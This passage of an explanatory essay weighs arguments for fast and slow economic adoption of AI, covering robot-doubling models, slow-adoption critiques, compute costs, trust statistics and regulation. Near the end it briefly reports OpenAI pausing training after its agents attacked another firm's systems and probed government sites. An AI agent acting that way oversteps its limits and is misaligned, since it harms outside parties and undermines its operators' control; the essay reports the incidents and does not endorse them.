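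He leaves out new inventions. Adding research to a model like this can make growth keep accelerating, because higher output pays for more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output further. As in the AI research loop, this happens only if the extra research effort outweighs the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

The start would be slower than these doubling times suggest, because the world has few robots. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation in 2024, or 177 per 10,000 manufacturing workers. If the number doubled every year, it would take nearly eight years to reach a billion. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total output takes several years to double, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

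Robots have been making robots for more than forty years without explosive growth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a $38 million plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in 1981, where robots built other robots with about 100 people supervising. Fanuc expected the plant's annual output to grow from $70 million to $300 million within five years. But making robots also requires steel, motors and electronics from other factories, and selling them requires customers with jobs that robots can do. General Motors found few such jobs when it tried to build a factory without workers in Saginaw, Michigan, later in the 1980s. Its robots could not tell car models apart or paint them properly, and the company eventually closed the plant.

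Binder replies that those robots could not see or think, whereas AI is beginning to let robots do both. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour that costs $30 an hour. At a third of a person's speed, it would still take only 18 weeks, so the price of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Their competence matters much more, but the model cannot predict when robots will be competent enough because it assumes they already are.

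Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If people had to do 30% of tasks, the limit would be 3.3-fold, which an economy doubling every year would reach in less than two years. Both figures assume that displaced workers can do the remaining work, but a lorry driver cannot retrain as an electrician in a few weeks, and training as a surgeon takes even longer.

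### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models keep improving quickly. Narayanan describes different limits on the speed of each stage, from research to widespread use. Researchers tend to concentrate on the same few methods, and developers struggle to turn a capable model into a reliable product. Users need time to learn, and safety concerns hold some of them back. Organisations, laws and norms then also have to change.

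The later stages can also slow the earlier ones. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took about two decades to develop because their builders had to learn from driving on real roads. Laboratory results can also fail to hold up in real use. Second Thoughts repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

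Radiology is a better test of whether AI's ability alone changes a profession. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. Ten years later, forecasters expect the profession to keep growing. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any identified skill. If he is right, better models alone would not have made Hinton's prediction come true.

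Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technologies had already made them fast. In a lawsuit, for example, lawyers on both sides might use AI to write more documents without reaching a verdict any sooner. This objection applies well to a tool that drafts documents, but less well to an agent that can do a whole job. It is also weaker if the new firms described above can skip a step that older firms keep out of habit.

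Their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They warned readers against adopting it out of disappointment with GPT-5 or abandoning it because of a future breakthrough. Evidence from inside AI laboratories therefore cannot refute the argument, but rapid growth in depth of use or in output could. They have not said how rapid that growth would have to be.

Investors had a similar argument in February 2026, after Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI had displaced office workers on a large scale, unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 38% (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Frank Flight, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued in the firm's *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption", meaning that AI might improve itself without companies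 adopting it at an accelerating rate.

Flight is right that faster AI progress would not necessarily bring faster use, but his evidence for slow adoption is mixed. He points to the stable share of people who use AI at work every day, but that share looks stable only when comparing certain months. He also says that technologies have spread along S-curves, which is broadly true but gives no information about speed, since some of those curves took 12 years and others several decades.

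Citadel Securities argues that the cost of computing would slow the replacement of office workers. Replacing them on a large scale would take vastly more computing power than companies use now, and that demand would push up the price. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, employers would keep the person. How much this would slow adoption depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with. If a worker costs $30 an hour and AI can do the same work for $3, the price of computing could rise tenfold before the worker became cheaper. High prices would also encourage companies to build more chip factories and data centres, so the effect would be strongest during the years it took to build them.

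### Which steps stay slow

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and cultural adjustment among the obstacles to using AI, and objects to dismissing them by simply citing competitive pressure. AI could help with some of these obstacles much more than others.

Old computer systems are the most promising case, because agents can already rewrite software. But software is not always the main obstacle. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, because so many institutions would have to agree to replace it.

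Medical trials are much harder to shorten. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes at least five years. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI helped companies choose better drugs and doubled the success rate, they would need half as many trials for each approved drug, though each trial would take just as long. Regulators could save more time by accepting earlier signs of success, such as a shrinking tumour, at the risk of approving drugs that do not help patients live longer.

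Trust takes time for statistical reasons as well as psychological ones. If an AI system handles n cases without a serious error, its users can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A hospital with 100 suitable cases a day would need 300 days, while a hundred such hospitals could pool their results and finish in three. Wide use therefore builds trust quickly, but hospitals may not allow it until they trust the system.

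Faster progress in AI could even slow its adoption. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a 300-day test will end after the model has been replaced, and the new model will need its own test. Companies may also put off a costly reorganisation if they expect a much better model next year.

In construction, robots could work through the night and AI could prepare a planning application in an afternoon, but neighbours would still have a right to object. A legislature can limit or remove that right in a single vote, or leave it unchanged for decades, so how long planning approval takes depends more on politics than on engineering.

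The slow share will also differ between industries. It might be 10% for an advertising agency and 60% for a drug company. If these guesses are right, Amdahl's law implies that the agency could change up to ten times as fast as before, and the drug company only 1.7 times. Fast and slow parts of the economy also depend on one another, so a company that designs medicines in a week still has to wait for the hospitals that test them.

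### Forecasts of growth and use

Most AI forecasts concern what machines will be able to do, but they are easily mistaken for forecasts of use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, discusses a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

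Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, AI researchers would expect deployment to come 69 years after capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the two medians should be close together. The gap is mostly evidence of how much the answers depend on wording, and is little guide to how fast AI will spread.

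Forecasts of growth come mainly from individuals, and they disagree because they assume different things about AI's abilities. The economist Daron Acemoglu's widely cited estimate is that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder criticises it for essentially assuming that AI will do no more than it could in 2023. Flight suggests that AI may do just enough to offset ageing populations and other burdens, which would keep growth in rich countries near 2% a year. Binder's forecast of yearly doubling depends on AI that can do all human cognitive work.

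Narayanan and Kapoor avoid detailed forecasts, but when people who expect much faster change asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

### Choosing the pace

People can also slow AI down on purpose. Binder thinks regulation will delay an automated economy but probably not prevent it, because any state or country that allowed robots would become much richer than its neighbours. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands will work, because the main techniques for building it are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

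These arguments are about stopping the technology everywhere. Governments can control its use much more easily, since a medical regulator needs no international treaty to decide which AI systems may treat patients in its own country. A national ban on AI in hospitals would work within that country, though it might do the country a great deal of harm.

AI companies can slow down too, as OpenAI did in 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another firm's systems. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a broader pause, which OpenAI said it would end only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses delayed new models but did not stop customers from using existing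 ones.

Governments have changed the pace of AI use in both directions. According to Binder, the United States briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare and may let some introduce AI sooner than the original timetable would have allowed.
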